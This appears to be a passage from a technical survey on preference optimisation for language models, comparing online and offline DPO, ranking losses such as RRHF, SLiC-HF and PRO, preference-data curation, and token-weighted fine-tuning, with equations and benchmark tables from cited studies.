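The fifth explanation is that reward models judge unfamiliar answers better. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one that computes its score from a language model's token probabilities, and with DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when they used each to choose the best of many summaries. But the ordinary reward model also did better on familiar kinds of summary, which better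 generalisation doesn't explain.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the language models that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all language models.

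DPO's loss looks like a reward model's, which makes it easy to miss that DPO has the harder problem. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model has to choose the next token. In the setting of the theorem, the value of a partial answer $y_{\le t}$ is

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\!\!\sum_{y'\text{ starting with }y_{\le t}}\!\! e^{r(x,y')}$$

where the sum covers every complete answer $y'$ that begins with those tokens. The best language model chooses tokens according to $Q$, so its parameters have to encode something about all the possible continuations. Each of $r$ and $Q$ determines the other, which is why the equivalence theorem holds. But getting from $r$ to $Q$ means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and DPO tries to learn $Q$ directly from the comparisons.

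If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be enough for summaries. The researchers found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as one the same size, and that a much larger one did no better.

The gap should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online DPO beat offline DPO by about one point at most. They also replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which here measures overlap with a human-written summary of the same post. A judge has to know that summary to apply the score, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the model could still improve.

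These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. However, the two-word result could also have arisen because there are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset is more likely to contain the good ones. The evidence is also limited to fairly small models and one summarisation dataset.

### The same data in a different order

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that it also matters whether the data is generated before or during training. They used four public preference datasets and IPO, a close relative of DPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters, both to label the original pairs and to judge the results. A smaller model, trained on those labels, judged the new answers during online training. At the same KL distance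 from the SFT model, online training generally gave better answers than offline training, and its best results were also better.

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair of answers from an online run, along with the small judge's verdicts. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from tiny numerical differences. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but when they were fully shuffled, the model did little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, even though it saw the same answers and verdicts. The exception was a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where fully shuffled data came close to online training.

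This complicates the explanation from Swamy and colleagues. The verdicts in the shuffled data came from a separate judge, so offline training already had the benefit of a judge that was easier to learn. The model also seems to need those verdicts to be on answers it is currently likely to write.

Better answers didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues had the very good model from the end of the online run write both answers in every pair. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the SFT model and worked less well than training on the original data. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model were more useful than pairs from two later stages of the run. For a preference loss, the answers' closeness to the starting model seems to matter more than their quality.

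The reason may be that a preference loss trains the model to separate two answers, which isn't the same as learning to write the better one. In the offline runs, the model learned to identify the preferred answer in 60% to 70% of the original pairs but became less likely to write that answer. Models from the online runs identified the preferred answer less than half the time but still wrote better answers.

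Tang and colleagues also tried an SFT loss, training only on the better answer in each pair. Online training still beat the original offline data on most of the datasets, but with this loss the shuffled data from the online run did about as well as online training. This is encouraging for curated data, because a fixed dataset can apparently be enough with an SFT loss if it contains the right answers. However, collecting this dataset required doing the online run first.

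Larger T5 models narrowed the gap but didn't close it, at least up to 11 billion parameters. T5 was already old in 2024, so the size of the gap may differ in current systems.

### Answers the dataset never contains

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through coverage, which is how well the data represents the answers a trained model might give. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, each with a starting probability of one-third. The dataset compares only A and B, and people prefer B. DPO's loss depends only on how much training changes the odds of B against A. If B becomes nine times as likely as A, the loss is the same for every outcome below.

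| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C disappears | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| C keeps its share | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| C takes over | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The loss does not depend on C, so C's probability depends on how the model generalises. In an example from Song and colleagues, B lies halfway between A and C in the features that the model uses. A change that makes B nine times as likely as A therefore also makes C nine times as likely as B, as the last row shows. If C is the best answer, DPO has found a good answer that was not in the dataset, even though B became less likely. If C is nonsense, the model has become much worse, and this cannot be detected from the loss or the dataset. In online training, the model starts to write C as soon as C becomes likely, and the reward model can then score it.

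Song and colleagues make this precise with a limit on how much more often a trained model gives an answer than the reference model does:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. The trained model's shortfall from the best possible model, in reward minus the KL penalty, is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\mathrm{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ has to hold for every possible model, but $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ only for models within a certain KL distance of the reference. RLHF can use the smaller constant because it measures the KL penalty on the model's own fresh answers, which keeps the model near the reference as long as the rewards are bounded. If the reference model never gives answer C, $C_{\mathrm{all}}$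 is infinite, and a DPO model can fit the data well yet be infinitely far from the reference in KL distance.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) studies an audio equaliser that users control by chat. After offline DPO with a weak KL penalty, the model broke the output format the system needed, because the loss compared two answers at a time and did not supervise the probabilities of any others. Online training penalised every formatting mistake as soon as the model made it.

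Controlling the drift doesn't need new judgements. HyPO, a hybrid method from Song and colleagues, keeps DPO's fixed comparisons but measures the KL penalty on fresh, unscored answers. On Reddit summaries, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and reduced the KL distance from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 28.4% with DPO to 30.7%. But it still did worse than published results for PPO on the summaries, so controlling the drift closes only part of the gap.

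Theorists disagree about how much coverage offline learning needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can't make any answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. They use this to prove that offline learning can succeed when the data covers only the best model rather than every possible one. Their method fits a model of people's preferences and then computes the best policy for it, so the result doesn't justify DPO. The $e^{1/\beta}$ limit is also very loose in practice, at about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

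*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds that coverage can improve during training. If each batch is large enough, an update brings the model closer to the best one. Its next answers are more informative, which makes the next update more accurate. The paper proves that a learner with samples only from the starting model needs data that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the target error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. On-policy DPO needs much less data.

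### How fresh does the data need to be?

Generating answers after every update takes a lot of compute, so it is useful to know how often a developer needs to do it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In their semi-online DPO, a copy of the model in training writes the answers, and the researchers update the copy only after a set number of steps. A program checked the maths answers and a reward model scored the chat answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers, so the runs differed mainly in how fresh the data was.

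| Copy updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the online gain on MATH-500 and a little under half on the two chat benchmarks. Updating the copy every 10 steps recovered nearly all of the rest on the chat benchmarks, and for maths, updating it every 100 steps was enough. Chat training used only 1,000 prompts, which the model got through in 32 steps, so with updates every 100 steps it would have trained on the same stale answers about three times. The chat gains may be slightly inflated, because the reward model favoured long answers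 and the online models learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length.

Semi-online training is also more practical. Between updates, the copy can write answers to many prompts in parallel while training continues.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms seem more sensitive to stale data. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) varied how many updates Qwen3-8B-Base received from each batch of its own answers. Average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16. One was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. A correction for stale tokens helped at every level but didn't remove the decline. Between 80% and 95% of the tokens still passed the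 correction's test for being on-policy, so even a fairly small mismatch can do some harm. DPO may be less sensitive because its loss doesn't assume that the current model wrote the answers.

A developer can also save effort by generating new answers for only some prompts. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to estimate whether new answers to a prompt would help, based on how well the model already agrees with an existing preference pair for that prompt. When they probably would, the model writes eight, and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a new pair. The loss combines the old and new pairs, with more weight on whichever seems more useful.

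| Method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| Offline DPO on filtered pairs | 20.7 | 28.5 |
| Offline SimPO | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 43.2 | 43.9 |

This method needed 58% as many newly scored prompts as online DPO and took about half the time. When the researchers refreshed every prompt and changed nothing else, the scores fell slightly, to 42.0 and 40.2. Old data can therefore still be useful, perhaps because it contains answers that the model wouldn't have written. The reward model learned from the same dataset that the offline methods used, so the gains don't come from new human judgements.

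Stale data may not explain the whole gap between online and offline training. SimPO used only the fixed pairs, yet it nearly matched online DPO on both benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (54.6 against 53.7) but about six points lower on AlpacaEval 2. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from a weakness of offline DPO.

### What better data could close

Some of the gap arises because the fixed data poorly matches the starting model, which a developer can fix by having that model write the answers. When Swamy and colleagues did so, with GPT-4o picking the better summary, offline DPO roughly matched a first round of online DPO. Filtering pairs written by other models is less promising. It hardly helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments, presumably because a filter can't add the answers that the model being trained would have given. Reweighting, which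 Song's 2026 survey describes as a common remedy for mismatched data, has the same limit. It reduces the mismatch by giving less weight to answers that the current model is unlikely to write, but it can't add missing ones.

A dataset finished in advance, however good, can't close the part of the gap that appears later in training, because the answers needed at step 500 depend on what the model has become by then. The offline data in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment came from the starting model and used the same scorers as the online data, but training on it still fell well short of online training. Developers can also collect fresh answers without a preference loss, by repeating best-of-n selection and SFT with each new model. The SFT results from Tang and colleagues suggest that this could recover much of the benefit.

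Fresh data doesn't require human preferences either. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to judge maths answers, and training on fresh data still beat training on fixed data. Online training can therefore keep its advantage even under the strong sense of "alone", if a judge without preference training is good enough. For open-ended chat, most developers still use a reward model.

Offline training can beat online training when the judge is weak. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model labelled pairs of answers to train a stronger one, Qwen2.5-3B. Offline training worked consistently better because the stronger model's new answers were unlike those the weak model had learned to judge. Tang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when their small judge became less accurate as online training went on.

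There is also little reason to expect a gap when answers are very short, when knowing how to judge an answer means knowing how to write it, or when the fixed dataset already covers nearly everything the model might say. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to disappear with unlimited comparisons, though they saw no sign of this in their data. They expect a larger gap for long conversations and for agents, which have to plan many steps ahead while a judge may only need to check the outcome.

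## What does a ranking teach that a single good answer does not?

SFT trains on one answer per request. A developer who samples eight answers, scores them and fine-tunes on the best discards the other seven and the information that they were worse. Ranking methods keep the worse answers and train the model to give them a lower probability than the better ones. These methods can also run on a fixed dataset, so researchers can use them to measure what comparisons add apart from any benefit of online training.

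### Three ranking losses from 2023

In 2023, several teams wanted a simpler alternative to PPO, which normally keeps four models in memory. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, needed only one or two models and about 30 extra lines of SFT code. Their method starts with several answers to a prompt, from any mixture of models and people, and a reward $r_i$ for each answer $y_i$. It then computes each answer's average log-probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage:

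$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The loss has a ranking term and an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x)$$

The sum covers every pair in which $y_i$ has a lower reward than $y_j$, and a pair adds to the loss only if the worse answer has the higher $p$. The SFT term uses only $y_{\mathrm{best}}$, the answer with the highest reward.

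Suppose a prompt has three answers, each ten tokens long:

| Answer | Reward | $p$ before training | $p$ later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 2 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| C | 1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Before training, B is ahead of A by 0.3 and C is ahead of A by 0.2, although A is the best answer. B and C are already in the right order, so that pair adds nothing, and the ranking term is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The SFT term is 10 × 1.2 = 12, for a total of 12.5. The ranking term pushes A up twice, once for each wrong pair, and pushes B and C down once each. The SFT term also pushes A up, but it contains neither B nor C. Later, all three answers are in order, so the ranking term is zero and the total is just the SFT term, which is now 8.

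RRHF's ranking term disappears as soon as the better answer has the slightest lead. SLiC-HF, from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, requires a margin $\delta$ between a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x)$$

The last term is SFT with weight $\lambda$ on a target answer, either human-written or the best sample. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta=1$, so the ranking term reaches zero once the better answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. For A and B in the table, the ranking term is 1 + 12 − 9 = 4 before training and zero later.

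PRO, from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, uses a whole ordered list. With $n$ answers numbered from best to worst, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}\;-\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$$

The first step of the sum compares the best answer with all the others. The next step drops the best answer and compares the second-best with those below it, and so on down the list. In the example, this sum falls from 1.92 to 1.58. It never reaches zero, because a bigger lead always reduces it further. A refined version also uses the size of the reward differences to push much worse answers down harder. RRHF pushes equally hard on every wrongly ordered pair, and *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) gives this as a reason for PRO's better results.

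With two answers, PRO's ranking term is $-\log\sigma(p_1-p_2)$, the Bradley-Terry form. Replacing $p_1$ and $p_2$ with DPO's implicit rewards gives the DPO loss. DPO is therefore the two-answer case of PRO, except that it has no SFT term and uses a reference model to limit how far the trained model moves.

### How much the worse answers add

Yuan and colleagues tested their ranking term by removing it. They started with Alpaca, whose answers had an average reward of −1.18. Fine-tuning on only the best answer to each prompt raised this to −1.14, while the full loss raised it to −1.03. The full loss's score nearly matched the −1.00 average of the best answers in the training data, so Yuan and colleagues call RRHF a "best-of-n learner". Fine-tuning on the best answers could in theory have reached the same level, but here it achieved only about a quarter of the gain.

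Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference in summarising Reddit posts. A small SFT model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on human preferences ordered them. The ranking model also judged the results against human-written summaries.

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 45.0% | 24 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight | 65.4% | 28 |
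| SLiC-HF on ranked pairs from the eight | 85.5% | 38 |

The win rates may exaggerate the gain, because SLiC-HF's summaries were longer and the judge was also used to choose the training data. But human raters ranked the models in the same order. They compared summaries of 100 posts, with one from each of these models and the original human summary for each post, and picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the best-of-eight model's 5%. SLiC-HF also stayed ahead when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

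However, better answers can matter more than a better loss function. On a set of human-labelled pairs, the average reward for LLaMA-7B was 48.8 with SFT, 52.8 with DPO and 55.4 with PRO. When the PRO researchers added a ChatGPT answer to each pair and ranked all three, PRO reached 68.0, close to ChatGPT's 68.5.

### Learning from two weak answers

In all these experiments, the best answer was usually worth copying, so the ranking only added to what SFT could already teach. A harder test uses pairs in which neither answer is as good as the model's own. Ai2 came close to this with Olmo 3, where SFT on the better answers made the model worse but DPO on the pairs improved it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the idea in more detail.

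They started with UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

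In a toy experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Llama initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing that preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it near 5.9. The model had learned the direction of the difference within each pair and gone far beyond any example, which is useful for real quality but risky for a trait that should be limited.

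Training the models to copy the better answers made them worse. As with Olmo 3, the improvement must therefore have come from the contrast between better and worse answers, which good examples alone don't provide.

Geng and colleagues then scaled this up, starting with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Ai2 had prepared for DPO in its Tülu 3 recipe. For each of that recipe's 271,000 prompts, they took one answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on Ai2's original pairs, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0.

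The 3-billion Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, twice as high as the model it was helping to train, so some of the gain may have come from good maths answers. A stricter test used the 1.5-billion model's answers as the preferred ones and a 0.5-billion model's answers as the rejected ones. The 1.5-billion model averaged only 45.8, yet DPO still raised the average of the model being trained to 59.3. That model's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5-billion model scored only 66.2.

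Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a direction in space, and the closer it points to the true direction, the more accurate it is. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the true direction, however weak both teachers are. The teachers' errors also affect the student, but in a space with many dimensions they seldom line up with the student's own errors. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

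Delta learning still depends on preference training. The labels needed no judge, but the model was trained with a preference loss, and the Qwen chat models had also been through preference optimisation.

### How good does the better answer need to be?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. They also started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They had a reward model sort five answers to each prompt into quality tiers, and ran DPO on different combinations of tiers. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback prompts.

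| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answer added nearly 11 points, while making the rejected answer worse added three. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues improved the preferred answers while keeping the reward gap roughly constant, which added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap with the same preferred answers added about one point.

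They also show that DPO, like the linear version of SPIN, is almost the same as SFT if the preferred answers stay fixed and the current model writes each rejected one. When $\beta$ is small, the downward pushes on the model's own samples cancel on average, because a model can't make all its own answers less likely at once. This leaves the SFT gradient and a small KL penalty. In practice, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same preferred answers.

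The two papers are mostly compatible. In both, DPO on mediocre answers improved the model, and beyond a certain point a wider quality gap between preferred and rejected answers added little. Geng and colleagues also found that gains were smaller when the preferred answers were far below the model's own level, but that quality mattered much less once they reached that level. Pan and colleagues, however, saw gains from better preferred answers all the way to the top quality tier.

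Part of the disagreement probably comes from the benchmarks. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, raising the preferred answers from low to best quality improved the score on GSM8K, a maths test, by only about one point. Pan and colleagues also don't report how their quality tiers compare with the model's own answers, so some of their gains may come from improving answers that were still below the level at which Geng and colleagues found that quality stops mattering. Even on AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' pairs from small Qwen models gave a score of 36.1, about the same as Pan and colleagues' best pairs, though Geng and colleagues used many more prompts.

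Pan and colleagues' own theory helps to explain how DPO can go beyond its preferred answers. Suppose preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. With perfect training, DPO would produce

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If an answer has probability 0.3 under $\pi_w$ and 0.2 under $\pi_l$, the ratio is 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO raises that ratio to the tenth power, which makes the answer about 58 times as likely, compared with an answer equally common in both sets. A small but consistent difference can therefore have a large effect. With $\beta=1$ and rejected answers drawn from the reference model, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, and DPO only reproduces the preferred answers, as perfect SFT would.

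How much a ranking adds depends on the developer's data. If the preferred answers are much better than the model's own, SFT on them can achieve most of the gain in chat scores. The model can learn much only from comparing preferred and rejected answers if the preferred ones are about as good as its own or worse.

### Cleaning up the comparisons

A mislabelled comparison can teach a model to prefer the worse answer. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five popular preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and Ai2's TuluDPO, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are near ties, and reward models make mistakes, but many of the pairs are probably mislabelled. Djuhera and colleagues found that training on such pairs made models worse.

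They built UltraMix, a new dataset, from all five. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a preferred answer that the reward model also scored higher, then dropped those whose preferred answer had a low score. The first version had 170,000 pairs and barely beat TuluDPO, because the filters had removed too many examples of general instruction-following. They fixed this by adding back 17,000 maths and coding pairs, and then 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning with slightly lower-quality prompts.

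| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on six other models. Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the mixture after seeing the first version's results on these benchmarks, so its scores may be slightly inflated. UltraMix is a good example of curation improving preference optimisation, but every model in the comparison still used DPO, so the results don't show that curation can replace preference optimisation.

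The best pairs may also depend on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much training on each pair would help a given model on held-out comparisons. The most useful pairs had mid-range estimates. Pairs with low estimates tended to be noisy or ambiguous, while those with very high estimates led the model to overfit to a narrow set of comparisons.

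The exact calculation is slow, so they used two faster substitutes. One measures how strongly the model's implicit rewards already favour the preferred answer, and the other measures how much the loss on a pair falls after training on the held-out comparisons. They kept pairs in the middle of both ranges. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on the selected 64% of pairs beat the SFT model on 87% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78% for the full dataset and 84% for a reward-model filter that kept the same number of pairs. The selection also helped with SLiC, so the benefit isn't specific to DPO.

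### One set of scored answers, two uses

A developer with several scored answers to each prompt can use both methods. Yin and colleagues used PiKa's scored answers for SFT and then for DPO, and each stage raised the model's chat scores.

The order matters. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which the curated data was 18,000 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and the preference loss was SimPO.

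| Use of the 18,000 answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Preference loss only, against the starting model's answers | 11.6 |
| SFT only | 20.1 |
| SFT, then preference loss against the new model's answers | 24.6 |

The GPT-4 Turbo answers were far better than anything the starting model wrote, so the model learned more from imitating them than from comparing them with its own. After SFT, the model's answers were closer to GPT-4 Turbo's, and training on comparisons between the two added another 4.5 points. More passes over the same preference data lowered the score to 22.4.

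Dong and colleagues got a better result by using the 18,000 answers to train a rewriting model. This model improved the current model's answers to new prompts, and the improved versions became the preferred answers in new pairs. After four rounds, the score was 32.1. A small curated set can therefore support several rounds of preference training, although its quality still came from GPT-4 Turbo.

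### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss only compares the two answers. Lowering the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10 therefore reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred answer's by 5 and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged. Tang et al. and Google DeepMind both saw preferred answers lose probability or fail to gain any.

The cause is that the two answers share the model's parameters. Let $u$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $v$ that of the rejected answer's. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $u-v$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

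$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\lVert u\rVert^2-u\cdot v,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\;\propto\;u\cdot v-\lVert v\rVert^2$$

If the answers have nothing in common, $u\cdot v$ is near zero, and the preferred answer becomes more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely. If they are similar, making the rejected answer less likely also lowers the probability of the preferred one. With $\lVert u\rVert^2=1$, $\lVert v\rVert^2=9$ and $u\cdot v=1.5$, the changes are −0.5 for the preferred answer and −7.5 for the rejected one. Both become less likely, but the loss still falls because the gap between them widens.

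An answer's probability can also fall because of its other comparisons. Pan and colleagues show this for an idealised case in which training adjusts each answer separately. DPO then raises an answer's probability if it wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins less often. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes less likely if the model's implicit rewards predict 80%.

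When DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely, whether this does any harm depends on what the model writes instead. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both answers became less likely, and the model got worse than it had been before training. They suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own.

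An SFT term on the preferred answer counteracts the fall in that answer's probability. RRHF and PRO both include one, and a developer can add one to DPO. But it makes sense only if the preferred answer is worth copying. With delta learning's weakest pairs, the term would train the model to imitate answers worse than its own.

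## What does feedback on single tokens add?

A filter accepts or rejects a whole answer, and a ranking compares whole answers, but a few tokens can decide whether an answer is any good. Suppose somebody asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and a model writes:

> Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40. Adding 35 minutes gives 11:75, which is 12:25. So the train arrives at 12:25.

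The train arrives at 12:15. The only mistake is the first "25", since the last sentence repeats that result. A filter that checks the arrival time throws away the good steps along with the bad one. If this is the rejected answer in a DPO pair, the loss pushes against every token in it, and *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO gives each rejected token the same weight, whether or not it caused the rejection. The filter also accepts an answer that reaches the right result by luck, and SFT then teaches the model its bad step too.

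### Weighting tokens within SFT

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, train only on the tokens that seem worth learning. They fine-tune a base model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ on part of the data to get a slightly better model $\pi'$, then score each token by how much its log-probability has risen:

$$s_t=\log\pi'(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 1.39, while a "the" that rises from 0.95 to 0.96 scores 0.01. Pang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring 60% of tokens in the whole dataset and leave the rest out of the loss, although the model still reads them as context. Because tokens are ranked across the whole dataset, a poor example can lose all its tokens while a good one keeps nearly all of them.

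| Tokens in the loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.2 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| All | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Random 60% | 49.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Best 60%, fixed $\pi'$ | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Best 60%, $\pi'$ updated as training goes on | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

The scores are averages over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Language models had already rated the examples and selected the best 50,000 from 300,000, so the gains came on top of ordinary curation. This fits the claim in *ssToken* (2025), credited to earlier work on pretraining, that even carefully curated examples contain tokens that teach nothing useful. But a stronger scoring model didn't always help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11 points higher than the original $\pi'$ on MMLU, yet using it to choose the tokens left the trained model's MMLU score unchanged.

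Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, keep every token but change its weight. Their argument starts from a comparison with reinforcement learning. Take one token of an example answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives it. If reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for writing that token and 0 for any other, the average reward would be $p$, and training would follow the gradient $\nabla p$. SFT follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead:

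$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

Both gradients point the same way, but the SFT gradient is $1/p$ times as large. That factor is 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 100 for a token with probability 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that SFT therefore overfits to unlikely wording in the examples. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), their remedy, cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

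$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

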